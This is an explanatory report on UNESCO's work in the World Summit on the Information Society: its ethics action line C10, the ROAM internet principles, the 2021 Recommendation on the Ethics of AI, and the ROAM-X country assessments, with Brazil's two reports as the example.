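# UNESCO, the World Summit on the Information Society and the Ethics of AI

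## UNESCO's role in the World Summit on the Information Society

The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) was a United Nations summit on information and communication technologies (ICTs), which in practice meant telephones, computers and the internet. It met twice, in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, organised it with the support of other UN bodies, including UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. The name WSIS also covers the follow-up, which has lasted more than twenty years. UNESCO is responsible for several themes in that follow-up, including ethics, and presents its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (2021) as its main achievement on that theme.

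### The summit's decisions and UNESCO's share of them

Governments adopted a Declaration of Principles and a Plan of Action at Geneva, then the Tunis Commitment and the Tunis Agenda. All four are political statements, not treaties. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, writes in *Implementing World Summit on the Information Society Outcomes* (2025) that the Geneva texts dealt with what ICTs could do for development, and the Tunis texts with financing, internet governance and the monitoring of results. In the Plan of Action, governments grouped the work under eleven themes, or "action lines", numbered C1 to C11, and set ten connectivity targets for 2015.

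In the Tunis Agenda, governments settled who would look after the action lines. They ruled out "any new operational bodies" and told each UN agency to act within its own mandate, under its own governing body and with the money it already had. An annex paired every line with one or more UN bodies as "possible moderators/facilitators", a list that governments described as "indicative and non-exhaustive". UNESCO is the only body listed for C8 and C9. It shares C3 with ITU and C10 with the UN Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC).

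Confirmation took most of the following year. WSIS's *Summary Report* (2006) records that ITU, UNESCO and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) convened some 132 participants in Geneva in February 2006 to discuss the facilitators. In October, participants at UNESCO's own consultations in Paris approved it as formal facilitator for C3, C7, C9 and C10, according to EDRi's *WSIS follow up at UNESCO* (2006), an account by a member of a European association of digital rights groups.

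UNESCO now counts six lines, although only five numbers appear in its list. C7, on applications of ICTs, has several parts, and UNESCO has two of them. UNESCO (2025) described its work in a submission to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD), which reviews WSIS follow-up each year. Leaving C10 aside for the moment, some examples are:

- C3, access to information and knowledge: UNESCO helps governments to draft laws on public access to official information, of which the world had 14 in 1990 and 140 in 2024.
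- C7, e-learning: its member states adopted a recommendation in 2019 on open educational resources, meaning teaching materials that people may freely use and adapt.
- C7, e-science: its member states adopted a recommendation on open science in 2021, with investment in shared research infrastructure as one of its areas for action.
- C8, cultural and linguistic diversity: UNESCO monitors a 2005 convention under which states make policies to protect and promote the diversity of cultural expressions.
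- C9, media: in 2012 UNESCO devoted the line's annual meeting to freedom of expression on the internet and social media.

### What a facilitator does

The terms of reference for facilitators (WSIS, 2006) describe a modest job. For each action line, the facilitator leads an open team of governments, companies, civil society groups and international organisations, and helps its members share information and avoid duplicating each other's work. The facilitator also reports to the lead agencies by the end of each December and attends a coordination meeting once or twice a year.

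Candidates to be facilitators had to show that they could "cover the costs of their own activities", so the ethics line brought UNESCO no money. A facilitator also cannot bind states, or compel governments or companies to act on the line or even attend. At the Paris consultations in 2006, EDRi counted some 60 to 70 participants, most of them from civil society and the private sector and relatively few from governments.

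UNESCO claims three roles in WSIS, as facilitator, coordinator and implementer. As a coordinator, it works with ITU, UNDP and UNCTAD on the follow-up to all eleven action lines. As an implementer, it runs its own programmes in education, science, culture and communication. In this role it has a budget and the power to adopt international standards through its member states, which no facilitator has. *Building Inclusive Knowledge Societies* (Souter, 2014), a review that UNESCO published, lists setting norms and standards among the five functions of UNESCO's programmes. That function comes from UNESCO's own mandate and would exist without WSIS.

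Coordination happens mainly through the UN Group on the Information Society and the WSIS Forum. The Group is a committee of UN agencies that the heads of those agencies set up in 2006 at the request of the Tunis summit. It tries to keep their digital programmes consistent, and UNESCO, ITU, UNDP and UNCTAD take turns chairing it. The same four agencies have organised the Forum since 2009 as a yearly conference open to governments, companies, academics and civil society. Facilitators hold their public meetings there, usually in short sessions. The ethics line was given 45 minutes on the morning of 6 July at the 2026 Forum (WSIS, 2026).

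The Tunis arrangement makes it hard to say what counts as WSIS follow-up. Governments told each agency to follow its own mandate, so UNESCO can report almost any programme on information or culture as implementation, whether or not anyone had the summit in mind when it began. For example, the convention on cultural expressions dates from the year of the Tunis summit, but it builds on a declaration on cultural diversity that UNESCO made in 2001, before WSIS first met. UNESCO accurately describes the convention as "in line with" C8, but this leaves open whether C8 influenced it.

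### The wording of C10

The ethics line is one paragraph in WSIS's *Plan of Action* (2003), with an opening sentence and four clauses. In the opening sentence, governments state that the information society "should be subject to universally held values", promote the common good and prevent abusive uses of ICTs.

In clause (a), governments call for steps to promote respect for peace and to uphold freedom, equality, solidarity, tolerance, shared responsibility and respect for nature, without saying who should take them. In clause (b), they ask "all stakeholders" to become more aware of the ethics of their own use of ICTs. In clause (c), the longest and most concrete, they ask everyone active in the information society to work for the common good, protect people's privacy and personal data, and act against abusive uses "as determined by law". Their examples of abuse are racist and xenophobic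 acts, hatred, violence, child abuse and child pornography, and human trafficking. In clause (d), they invite stakeholders, especially academics, to continue research on the ethics of ICTs.

Three of C10's four clauses name who they apply to, in each case nearly everyone. C10 gives governments no duty that companies and private users do not share. It contains no deadline, target, or request for a code, standard or report. The co-facilitators that later joined UNESCO reflect clause (c) at least in part. WSIS's *Action Line C10* lists them as ECOSOC, the World Health Organization and ECPAT International, a network that campaigns against the sexual exploitation of children.

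Artificial intelligence was not on the summit's agenda, and C10 refers only to ICTs. That term is broad enough to include AI systems, so the duty in clause (c) to protect personal data applies to them directly. The rest of the clause fits AI less well because it concerns abuses that people commit against others through a network. The makers and users of a biased hiring program may intend no harm, and governments in 2003 wrote nothing in C10 about how to design such a system or who should be responsible for its decisions. Deriving AI ethics from C10 therefore means relying mostly on its opening sentence and clause (a), its two most general parts.

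### Knowledge societies

C10 left UNESCO free to decide which ethics to promote, and UNESCO already had a view on this. Kuhlen (2011) wrote in *Ethical Foundations of Knowledge as a Commons* that one might have expected the UN to put UNESCO in charge of the summit. The UN chose ITU, its telecommunications agency, and UNESCO argued throughout the preparations that technology was only part of the subject. Instead of the "information society", UNESCO spoke of the "knowledge society", usually in the plural.

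UNESCO defines knowledge societies as those in which people can acquire information, turn it into knowledge and understanding, and use that to improve their livelihoods and contribute to their communities. A farmer with a telephone signal can receive a list of market prices, but for UNESCO's purposes it matters more whether she can read it, whether it is in her language, whether she can trust it and whether it helps her bargain. The principles that UNESCO says it brought into the Geneva Declaration therefore go well beyond equipment. They include freedom of expression, universal access to information, access to education, cultural and linguistic diversity, free and pluralistic media, training in ICTs and a central role for science. UNESCO set out the idea of knowledge societies at length in its 2005 report *Towards Knowledge Societies*, on the role of knowledge in development, and returned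 to it in a second report in 2013.

The plural in "knowledge societies" fits the emphasis on diversity, since societies with different languages and cultures will use knowledge differently. Kuhlen proposes that knowledge societies are the goal and information societies supply the means, because people can access another person's knowledge only after someone has recorded it in a book, a file or another form that can be shared. He adds that UNESCO has not used the two terms consistently.

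UNESCO had partial success at Geneva. Governments committed to a society in which everyone can "create, access, utilize and share information and knowledge", but they kept calling it the Information Society. In 2025, UNESCO was still trying to get its own term, "knowledge societies", into the UN's twenty-year review of WSIS.

Kuhlen, who held the German UNESCO chair in communication for more than twelve years, also makes the most serious criticism of the concept. He sees a "permanent contradiction" in UNESCO's position, because it promises everyone access to knowledge but accepts without question that companies may own knowledge and make it scarce. In copyright law, UNESCO upholds the "three-step test", under which a state may allow free use of a protected work only in certain special cases, and only if the use neither conflicts with the work's normal commercial exploitation nor unreasonably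 harms the owner's legitimate interests. Kuhlen argues that this leaves universal access mostly limited to government records and works already in the public domain. He would instead treat knowledge as a commons, a resource that belongs to everyone and that businesses may exploit if they compensate the public.

He gives the best reply himself, which is that UNESCO is an organisation of governments that have signed copyright treaties, and its secretariat cannot disown those treaties. The history of an earlier UNESCO text, the 2003 recommendation on multilingualism and universal access to cyberspace, supports his point. *Information for All* (Pohle, 2016) uses UNESCO's archives to trace the six years of work that led to its adoption. Member states agreed fairly easily on languages and on access to networks, but they fought over the public domain and exceptions to copyright. On those issues,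 a few Western governments, publishers' organisations and the United States, which was not then a member, got the secretariat's wording softened.

This explains UNESCO's silence about ownership, but it doesn't help a farmer who cannot afford the manual. UNESCO's later recommendations on open educational resources and open science are a stronger answer. They encourage authors and public funders to share their work voluntarily, which widens access without changing copyright law, but they do little to widen access to knowledge whose owners prefer to sell it.

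### Ethics work before AI, and the draft Code

UNESCO took up the ethics of the internet before the summit, holding three "INFOethics" conferences between 1997 and 2000. Experts there discussed online privacy and the commercial use of personal data years before either was a popular concern. Participants at the second conference declared knowledge a public good, but Kuhlen notes that UNESCO never officially approved the statement. Pohle (2014), in *UNESCO and INFOethics*, traces UNESCO's later arguments about digital ethics back to these conferences.

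Work under C10 started slowly. At the Paris consultation in October 2006, UNESCO proposed dividing the action line into fundamental values, awareness, and policies on privacy and illegal use. Many participants objected, according to EDRi, that C10 was vaguer than the other action lines and cut across them. The meeting dropped the plan in favour of a survey of existing initiatives.

Regional conferences followed in Santo Domingo (December 2006), Tshwane in South Africa (February 2007), Strasbourg (September 2007) and Hanoi (March 2008). Capurro and Britz (2010), who helped to run part of the programme, describe them in some detail in *In Search of a Code of Global Information Ethics*. The Tshwane meeting drew more than 90 scholars, most of them from Africa. It led to a network of African researchers in information ethics and, in 2009, to a three-day workshop for African officials on the ethics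 of putting government services online. Clauses (b) and (d) call for results of this kind.

UNESCO also wanted something more formal, a global code of ethics. An early draft, the *Proposed Code of Ethics for the Information Society*, is dated 2007, with the day and month left blank. It repeats much of the language of C10 and adds provisions on privacy, public records, open standards and licences that make it easier to share work. Any "stakeholder" could sign, attach commitments of its own, and withdraw at any time. An observatory "could be established" to monitor compliance. The draft still includes, in brackets, a comment from the African meeting that the article on human rights and privacy was too general and should be clearer about what individuals, organisations and governments must each do.

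An informal working group then prepared another version for UNESCO's Information for All Programme, an intergovernmental programme on access to information. In March 2010 the programme's council of member states said the Code should ideally be non-binding, a set of principles states could draw on for national codes. Kuhlen, who reports this, says discussion was still going on.

Work on the draft Code seems never to have reached a conclusion. UNESCO's *10-Year WSIS Action Line Facilitator's Reports on the Implementation of WSIS Outcomes*, prepared for the ten-year review of WSIS in 2014, sums up the organization's work on Action Line C10 but does not name the Code. It mentions only an "ongoing discussion" of "possible voluntary codes" for conduct online. ITU's *Report on the WSIS Stocktaking 2018* describes a "reflection process" for UNESCO's member states on the ethics line, meant to build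 consensus and identify areas of concern. The process ended in a document on UNESCO and the ethical dimensions of the information society.

UNESCO did not explain in 2014 why there was no code, but the most likely reason is reluctance among member states. In November 2013, they argued at length over a resolution on internet issues, including ethics, because a significant number of them feared for national security, innovation and economic growth. According to Pohle, they adopted it only after an important revision. Although this dispute was not about the Code, it involved the same governments and the same subject, and the 2003 recommendation had run into similar trouble.

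Some of the scholars involved had other doubts. Capurro and Britz thought a common declaration was possible and even necessary, but they warned that people in different regions would interpret the same words differently. Privacy, for instance, means something different in Buddhist traditions than it does in the West. They also feared that a code might make its signatories complacent and close a discussion that should stay open. These are reasonable worries about any global text on ethics, though nothing suggests that they determined what happened to this one.

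In its 2014 summary, UNESCO named big data analysis and the Internet of Things, the connection of everyday objects to the network, as new technologies that raised ethical concerns, but not yet AI. By 2021 the facilitator of C10 was a specialist from UNESCO's section for bioethics and the ethics of science and technology, according to a list in eTrade for all's *WSIS Action Line Facilitators Meeting* (2021). The draft Code had come from a programme run by a different department, the Communication and Information Sector, which was still responsible for C9. By WSIS's numbering, the eleventh C10 meeting took place in June 2017 and the twelfth, a one-hour online meeting, on 3 May 2021. UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation in November 2021.

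## What the ROAM principles and the 2021 Recommendation say

The draft Code seems never to have been adopted, but in 2015 UNESCO's member states endorsed four principles for the internet, known by the initials ROAM, and in 2021 they adopted the Recommendation. The ROAM principles came directly out of UNESCO's work on WSIS, while the Recommendation is much more loosely connected to it.

### The ROAM principles

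In the resolution on internet issues that caused so much argument in November 2013, member states asked UNESCO for a study, which came to cover access to information, freedom of expression, privacy and ethics online. UNESCO took a draft to a conference in Paris in March 2015. The participants backed 38 "options" for its future work, listed in UNESCO's *Outcome document* (2015), and one option was to support the ROAM principles. The other options give an idea of what each principle involves:

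- Human rights: people have the same rights online as offline. A government that intercepts emails, for example, has to respect the right to privacy just as it would when opening letters.
- Openness: people should be able to build on the internet and reuse what they find there. Governments can publish their data for anyone to use, and scholars their articles. UNESCO also puts open technical standards and open markets under this heading.
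- Accessibility to all: everyone should be able to afford the internet and use it, including people with disabilities. Public centres can provide a connection for those who have none at home.
- Multistakeholder participation: companies, civil society, engineers and users should help to make internet policy, so a government drafting an internet law should consult them. IFLA's *Does the Internet Work for Everyone?*, a briefing from the international library federation, describes this as giving everyone a chance to influence how the internet works.

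UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of all its member states, endorsed the principles in November 2015, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *DC on Internet Universality Indicators*. EuroDIG's *UNESCO and Internet issues* (2016) records that the Conference also adopted the outcome document with its 38 options. These decisions made ROAM UNESCO's official position on the internet but created no duties for states.

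Member states had asked for the study as part of UNESCO's work on the summit, and UNESCO (2015) listed it in that year's WSIS report. Five of the 38 options come under C10's subject, the ethical dimension of the information society. In one of them, the participants proposed that UNESCO promote "human rights-based ethical reflection, research and public dialogue" on new technologies. That is broad enough to include AI, although they were asking for discussion, not an international standard.

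### The making of the Recommendation

The proposal for a standard on AI came from a different part of UNESCO, the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST), a group of independent experts that has advised UNESCO since 1998. COMEST published a report on the ethics of robots in 2017 and a preliminary study on the ethics of AI in 2019. UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), a briefing for the people who would write the first draft, describes the 2019 study as the technical basis for what followed. COMEST concentrated on AI's effects on UNESCO's own fields of culture, education, science and communication, and suggested considering peace, sustainability, gender equality and Africa separately.

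In November 2019 the General Conference passed 40 C/Resolution 37, which instructed the Director-General to prepare a recommendation within two years. In March 2020 she appointed 24 independent experts from all of UNESCO's regions. They worked online because of the pandemic and had a first version by early May.

UNESCO consulted the public on that version between June and August. Its *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reports more than 800 responses to an online survey, about 1,000 participants in meetings and workshops, and more than 50,000 comments in all. The experts revised their text and sent it to governments in September.

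The negotiation between governments was slower. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021) records that 48 member states sent written comments and 102 took part in the talks, which opened online in April 2021. After five days, the delegates had covered only a small part of the text. They needed another 12 days of consultations to get through more than 300 amendments, and finished at a second session in June.

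The experts' draft of the Recommendation said that people "have the right to be aware" when an algorithm makes a decision. Some governments would recognise only the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so the final version says that people should be "fully informed". It also omits a paragraph telling states to develop an international legal framework, and the word "weaponization" in a list of ethical issues. Russia secured an addition saying that states would apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis".

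On other points the text became stronger. The sentence against social scoring and mass surveillance was added after the experts' draft. The draft reserved life-and-death decisions for humans, and the final version extends this to decisions with effects that are hard to reverse. The final version also refers to the "precedence and universality of human rights" over local customs. Russia and Iran tried to have the reference to precedence removed but failed.

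The General Conference adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021, when UNESCO had 193 members. Kaushik (2021), in *UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*, points out that they included China but not the United States, which had left at the end of 2018 and attended the negotiations only as an observer. The United States rejoined in July 2023. In July 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would leave again on 31 December 2026, so it is still a member as of early December 2026. Its departure will again put the home of many of the largest AI companies outside the Recommendation, though the text does not bind members either.

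### Legal status

UNESCO member states can adopt a convention, which binds the states that ratify it, or a recommendation, which needs no ratification. Under UNESCO's rules, a recommendation sets out "principles and norms for the international regulation of any particular question" and invites states to apply them through their own laws or by other means. UNESCO told the drafters that the purpose was to influence national law and practice, and that member states would be invited to report on their measures, generally every four years.

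UNESCO's constitution requires member states to bring each recommendation to the attention of their competent authorities and to report on what they have done about it. These reports are the nearest thing to an enforcement mechanism, but a state can report that it has done nothing without breaking any rule.

### What the Recommendation contains

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2022, has a long preamble and 141 numbered paragraphs. It does not define AI, because any definition would soon be out of date. Instead, it describes AI systems as those that can process data and information "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", typically including reasoning, learning, perception, prediction, planning or control. This description covers both spam filters and chatbots. The Recommendation applies to the whole life of a system, from research to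 dismantling, and to everyone involved, including users.

Four values come first: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. According to UNESCO's rapporteur, the passage on interconnectedness draws on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people are human through other people. Ten principles then make the values more specific:

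- proportionality and doing no harm
- safety and security
- fairness and non-discrimination
- sustainability
- privacy and data protection
- human oversight
- transparency and explainability
- responsibility and accountability
- public awareness and literacy
- governance that involves all stakeholders and adapts to change

Most of the text, though, covers eleven policy areas: ethical impact assessment, governance, data, development and international cooperation, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication and information, the economy and labour, and health and social well-being. Some of the advice is specific. For example, governments should see that recommendation algorithms make local culture easier to find, consider "safety net" programmes for workers who cannot retrain, and ensure that people can tell whether they are dealing with a machine and can refuse to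 deal with one.

In the Recommendation's best-known sentence, in paragraph 26, UNESCO's members agreed that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour and treating them better or worse as a result. Gabriela Ramos, who spoke for UNESCO on the text, called such technologies invasive and an infringement of human rights, but she named no country, as the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* noted. The Recommendation does not define either practice, so a government can claim that its cameras are for ordinary policing.

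UNESCO's members agreed that states should ensure that ethical and legal responsibility for an AI system can always be traced to a person or an existing legal entity, such as a company. People may let a machine make some decisions because it works better, but they remain answerable for the outcome. As a rule, they should not let it make life-and-death decisions.

For the same reason, states should not give AI systems legal personality, the status that allows a company to own property, sign contracts and be sued. A system with that status could be held responsible for harm that its maker or owner had caused. Most delegates strongly supported this provision. Japan commented that there was no international consensus and that it was important "not to close the door" on the discussion.

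The member states also asked UNESCO to develop two tools, neither of which any country has to use. The Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) assesses how prepared a country is to apply the Recommendation, and the Ethical Impact Assessment (EIA) examines the likely effects of a particular AI system. Russia complained that the section on monitoring overemphasized evaluation, which it said was not UNESCO's job. Other delegates disagreed and pointed out that they had already limited UNESCO's help to "interested" member states.

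### The link to WSIS

WSIS appears once in the Recommendation, in a preamble paragraph that begins "Also noting" and lists a dozen instruments, including General Assembly resolution 70/125, the outcome of the 2015 review of WSIS. The same paragraph lists the ROAM principles, along with declarations on climate ethics, bioethics and the rights of indigenous peoples. None of the 141 operative paragraphs mentions WSIS, C10 or ROAM. In the part on promoting the Recommendation, UNESCO's members named COMEST and two bioethics committees as the bodies that would help, but not the WSIS process.

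The passages that UNESCO quotes from the 2019 mandate give the WSIS claim no more support. In them, the General Conference decides that a standard on AI ethics is "timely and relevant" and tells the Director-General to prepare one, without mentioning WSIS or C10. These passages contain only the decision itself, so the resolution may still mention WSIS or C10 among its reasons.

The briefing of April 2020 provides better evidence. In its introduction, UNESCO told the 24 experts that the summit had asked it to lead international work on the ethics of the information society, and that the General Assembly had confirmed this in 2015. It also recommended ROAM as a way of assessing AI, citing a 2019 UNESCO publication that had done so. UNESCO was therefore claiming WSIS as part of its authority before the experts had finished a first draft, and did not invent the connection after the Recommendation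 had succeeded.

Apart from Iran, governments showed little interest in the connection. Iran asked for a reference to the Tunis Agenda in the preamble, but it submitted the amendment after the deadline, so the chairperson could not put it up for discussion. It also wanted to delete the reference to UNESCO's internet indicators, which are based on ROAM, but the other delegates refused. When delegates shortened the preamble in June 2021, they moved the OECD's AI principles and ITU's AI summits to an annex of the rapporteur's report but kept the paragraph containing WSIS and ROAM. At most, this suggests they regarded WSIS as a proper part of the background. The proposal and much of the early thinking came from COMEST.

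### The Recommendation against C10, clause by clause

A text can implement a mandate without naming it, so the table pairs each part of C10 with the closest provisions of the Recommendation.

| C10 | Closest provisions, by paragraph | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Opening: universal values, the common good, preventing abuse | 5 and 8: a universal framework of values, AI for the good of humanity, preventing harm | Close, and just as general |
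| (a) Peace, freedom, equality, solidarity, tolerance, shared responsibility, respect for nature | 7 and 13–24: shared responsibility and the four values | Close, with more detail on the environment |
| (b) Awareness of the ethics of one's own use of ICTs | 44–45 and 101–103: public education about AI | Close, but governments do more of the work |
| (c) Privacy and personal data | 32–34 and 72–74: data protection laws, privacy assessments, access to one's own data and its erasure | Close, and far more detailed |
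| (c) Racism, hatred, violence, child abuse, trafficking | 28–29, 55, 66, 90 and 114: bias, malicious uses, harassment, trafficking, hate speech | Partial |
| (d) Research on the ethics of ICTs | 82, 107–108 and 110: funding, ethics training, work across disciplines | Close |

Much of the match would be hard to avoid, because almost any broad statement on AI ethics will include human rights, privacy, education and research, whether or not its writers have heard of C10. The list of abuses in clause (c) is a better test because it is the most distinctive part of C10, and the two texts differ most there. The Recommendation deals with hate speech mainly by teaching people to recognise it. It mentions trafficking in passing and does not mention child sexual abuse, despite several paragraphs on children. That omission has become more serious since 2021, because people now use image generators to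 produce sexual images of children.

The Recommendation adds more than it omits, including provisions on explaining automated decisions, testing systems before their release, liability for harm, gender and employment. UNESCO directs most of it to governments, which are to pass laws, fund programmes and supervise companies. This largely answers the 2006 complaint that C10 was too vague, but not for ICTs other than AI.

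### Objections to the text

Three days after the adoption, IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) reported that UNESCO's members include states known to use AI for the kind of surveillance they had just rejected. No one can force those states to stop. Kaushik adds that even a willing government would find some provisions hard to apply. For example, the Recommendation says governments should take "appropriate measures" to monitor AI systems, but doesn't explain which measures are appropriate. It also says they should let oversight bodies monitor AI systems in the courts, but Kaushik doubts that a data protection authority can supervise an independent judiciary.

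The negotiating record indicates that the Recommendation's lack of legal force helped to keep its wording strong. When Russia and Iran wanted to make the paragraph on open data subject to national legislation, a large majority refused, partly because the text was not binding. Delegates gave the same reason for not weakening the passage on business too much. A treaty would probably have had weaker wording. But the lack of legal force also made it easy for governments to vote for principles they had no intention of following. Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, said that UNESCO would ask all members to report regularly on their progress, according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*. That puts some pressure on them, provided that they do report and that someone reads the reports critically.

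A different worry is that "ethics" offers weaker protection than human rights law. In many countries people can go to court over a violation of their rights, whereas ethical principles can be interpreted by whoever applies them. UNESCO's rapporteur reports that some delegations shared this worry and feared readers would see human rights as outdated and ethics as their replacement. The chairperson of the expert group assured them that nobody meant to replace the law, but the delegations insisted on a clear hierarchy with human rights law at the top. In the Recommendation's final paragraph, the member states added that nothing in the text alters states' obligations under international law.

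This mostly answers the objection for existing rights. Working from ethics also allowed UNESCO to address matters that rights law barely covers, such as children's attachment to companion robots. But for new protections, governments did choose the weaker basis when they turned the "right to be aware" of an automated decision into something that merely ought to happen.

The Recommendation is least detailed on the risks from the most capable AI systems. Its principle on safety and security is two sentences long, and the second is about access to good training data. In paragraph 64, UNESCO's members call for international standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency" and for research on security risks. They say nothing about systems that their developers might fail to control, or that might help someone build a weapon, and they set no stricter rules for more powerful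 systems.

UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they limited it to ethical issues within UNESCO's mandate. Some delegations wanted more references to peace, security and stability, but the majority thought the text already had enough. Its general provisions still apply to advanced systems. These include provisions on risk assessment, human control of irreversible decisions, and testing before release where human rights may be at risk. They give a government grounds to ask a developer for a safety assessment, but they don't help it decide how much risk is too much.

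## What country assessments and state reports show

The effect of the ROAM principles and the Recommendation depends on what national governments do, and UNESCO offers countries an assessment based on each. A ROAM-X assessment covers a country's whole internet, from the price of a connection to the law on free speech, while the RAM covers its readiness for AI. Both assessments are voluntary and end in non-binding recommendations to the government.

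### How a ROAM-X assessment works

UNESCO spent two years developing the ROAM-X indicators, with support from Sweden and several internet organisations. In November 2018 the council of its communication programme, a body of member states, endorsed their use "on a voluntary basis". The original set had 303 indicators, 109 of them "core", according to UNESCO's *Assessing Internet Development in Brazil* (2019), the first national report. The Communication Initiative, a network for people who work in development, says UNESCO grouped them under 124 questions.

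Some indicators are numbers, such as the share of people online. Most require judgement, for example about how well a country's policies protect human rights online, or how much officials involve other groups in making those policies.

The council encouraged "all stakeholders" to carry out assessments, so a research institute can take the lead. The organisers go through seven steps, listed in CGI.br's *Segunda Geração de Indicadores de Universalidade da Internet da UNESCO no Brasil* (2025), a presentation to the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br):

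1. Form a research team and a multistakeholder advisory board.
2. Draw up a plan for the research.
3. Collect the data.
4. Analyse them.
5. Write the report and its recommendations.
6. Validate the results and publicise them.
7. Follow up and monitor.

The advisory board includes people from government, business, universities, civil society and the technical community. UNESCO expects it to guide the research, validate the recommendations and help carry them out. Such a board gives a government's critics a say in the findings. It can also improve the data, because companies and campaign groups know things officials do not.

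How well assessments work depends on the country. At the UN's yearly Internet Governance Forum in December 2024, a UNESCO official who had worked on assessments in Tunisia and central Africa described the obstacles. According to the transcript, he put political will first, followed by mistrust between the participants. He also said that civil society had little room to act in some countries, and that it was hard to keep everyone involved for the year or two an assessment takes. UNESCO had struggled to carry out assessments in other countries, he added. The countries on UNESCO's list are therefore likely to be more open to criticism than those missing from it.

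UNESCO does not rank the results. Tawfik Jelassi, its Assistant Director-General for communication and information, said that it had "never done any comparative studies nor rankings of member states", according to Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #191 High-Level Launch* (2024). This lets poor countries take part with less fear of embarrassment, although the official from the African assessments said that many governments still did not understand the rule. The lack of a ranking also removes a source of pressure on governments that do badly.

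By December 2024, 40 countries had used the indicators: 17 in Africa, 12 in Asia and the Pacific, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, three in Europe and three among the Arab states. Not all had published a report. In 2026, the Brazilian research centre Cetic.br counted 41 countries, including Brazil, which suggests that few have completed an assessment since December 2024.

### The 2024 revision

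UNESCO began reviewing the indicators in 2023. It studied the existing reports, interviewed and surveyed the countries that had taken part, and held consultations until September 2024. Fabio Senne of Cetic.br, who helped with the revision, said that users had asked for simpler questions and for indicators that were easier to apply.

The revised framework appeared on 15 December 2024 (Webber 2024, *Launch of revised framework*). It has 133 indicators, 56 per cent fewer than before, and 88 of them are core. The number of questions fell to 81, of which 49 are core.

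UNESCO also added two themes. Under "environmental impact", researchers look for a policy on electronic waste, evidence of recycling, and the digital sector's share of national energy use and carbon emissions. Under "advanced digital technologies", they check whether the country has a legal framework and a strategy for AI, and whether groups outside government helped develop them. They also check whether anyone monitors the use of AI or assesses its effects on human rights, society and the environment.

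The 2018 version had a theme called "legal and ethical aspects of the internet". The new version has no theme of that name but keeps part of the content elsewhere. Brazil's first report covered complaints about human rights violations online under that theme, and its second covered similar complaints under "trust and security".

UNESCO does not treat ROAM-X as ethics work in its reporting either. In its submission to the CSTD, it put the ROAM-X indicators under C3, on access to information, and the RAM under C10, on ethics. But ROAM-X is more closely connected to the summit, because UNESCO promotes it as a way to measure progress on WSIS commitments and traces the RAM's mandate only to the Recommendation.

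### Brazil's two assessments

Brazil was the first country to use the indicators, in a 2018 pilot, and one of the first to try the revised set. In the 2019 report, researchers found a strong legal framework, but UNESCO's summary also mentions poor enforcement in some areas and serious shortcomings in internet access.

Cetic.br released the second report, *Avaliação do Desenvolvimento da Internet no Brasil*, in May 2026. Its researchers assessed all 133 indicators between March and July 2025, using laws, official statistics, academic studies, press reports and a few interviews.

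The researchers again found good laws that were weakly applied in Brazil. The constitution and statutes protect privacy, free expression and access to public information. But officials often refuse requests for information by saying they must protect personal data, and the federal audit court has found some of these refusals improper. The researchers were also concerned about facial recognition in policing and about state bodies that share personal data without enough safeguards.

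More Brazilians use the internet than before, but the quality of their access still depends on income and education, and price remains one of the main barriers. Senne reported that black women had much lower levels of "meaningful connectivity", which covers the quality of people's access as well as whether they have it (Digital Watch, *Day 0 Event #119 Roam X Driving WSIS Implementation and Digital Cooperation*, 2025).

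The new themes exposed gaps in Brazil's data. The country has no official statistics on its data centres, although the energy ministry has received requests for grid connections that could add up to 9 gigawatts of demand by 2035. Brazil produced more than two million tonnes of electronic waste in 2019 and recycled less than 3 per cent of it.

On AI, the researchers found a national strategy from 2021, a plan for 2024 to 2028 and a bill that the Senate had passed in December 2024 and the lower house was still considering. They found no established procedure for judging the social, legal or environmental effects of AI, even though public bodies use automated systems in policing, health and education. They also found no permanent arrangement for consulting civil society on AI policy.

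Cetic.br addresses its recommendations separately to government, companies, civil society and the technical and academic community. Some examples are:

- The government should stop officials from misusing data protection to withhold public information.
- It should write a new plan for connectivity, with possible subsidies for people on low incomes.
- It should develop a strategy on the environmental effects of digital technology.
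- Companies should accept independent audits of their automated systems.
- Researchers should develop ways to audit algorithms, and environmental measures for AI and data centres.

It is too early to say what will come of these. The 2019 report has had longer to take effect, and Brazil has changed since then. In 2023 the government began making real use of a telecommunications fund to extend digital infrastructure. It has also made the data protection authority a full regulatory agency, and in 2025 Brazil passed a law to protect children online. Cetic.br describes these changes in its executive summary but does not credit the 2019 report for any of them.

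Brazil's Congress passed the country's main internet laws before the 2019 report: the general internet law in 2014 and the data protection law in 2018. Demi Getschko, who heads Cetic.br's parent organisation, writes in the 2026 report that CGI.br's ten principles of 2009 opened the way for both. Brazil therefore had much of what ROAM recommends before its first assessment. The 2026 report repeats the main criticisms from 2019, so either Brazil did not act on them or its measures have not yet been enough.

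The Brazilian assessments are less independent than they look. CGI.br acted as the advisory board for both, and Cetic.br, which helped write and revise the indicators, belongs to CGI.br's executive arm. One subject was how Brazil governs its internet, which largely means CGI.br itself. Cetic.br says that others cite the Brazilian model as an international reference, warns against bills that would weaken it, and recommends strengthening it. Outside experts reviewed each part of the second report, and the praise may be fair, but it would be more convincing from an assessor with no connection to CGI.br.

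Brazil is also unusually easy to assess because Cetic.br has surveyed internet use there since 2005, and few developing countries have anything similar. Cetic.br's head, Alexandre Barbosa, named the availability and quality of data as a main difficulty in many countries.

### How the RAM works

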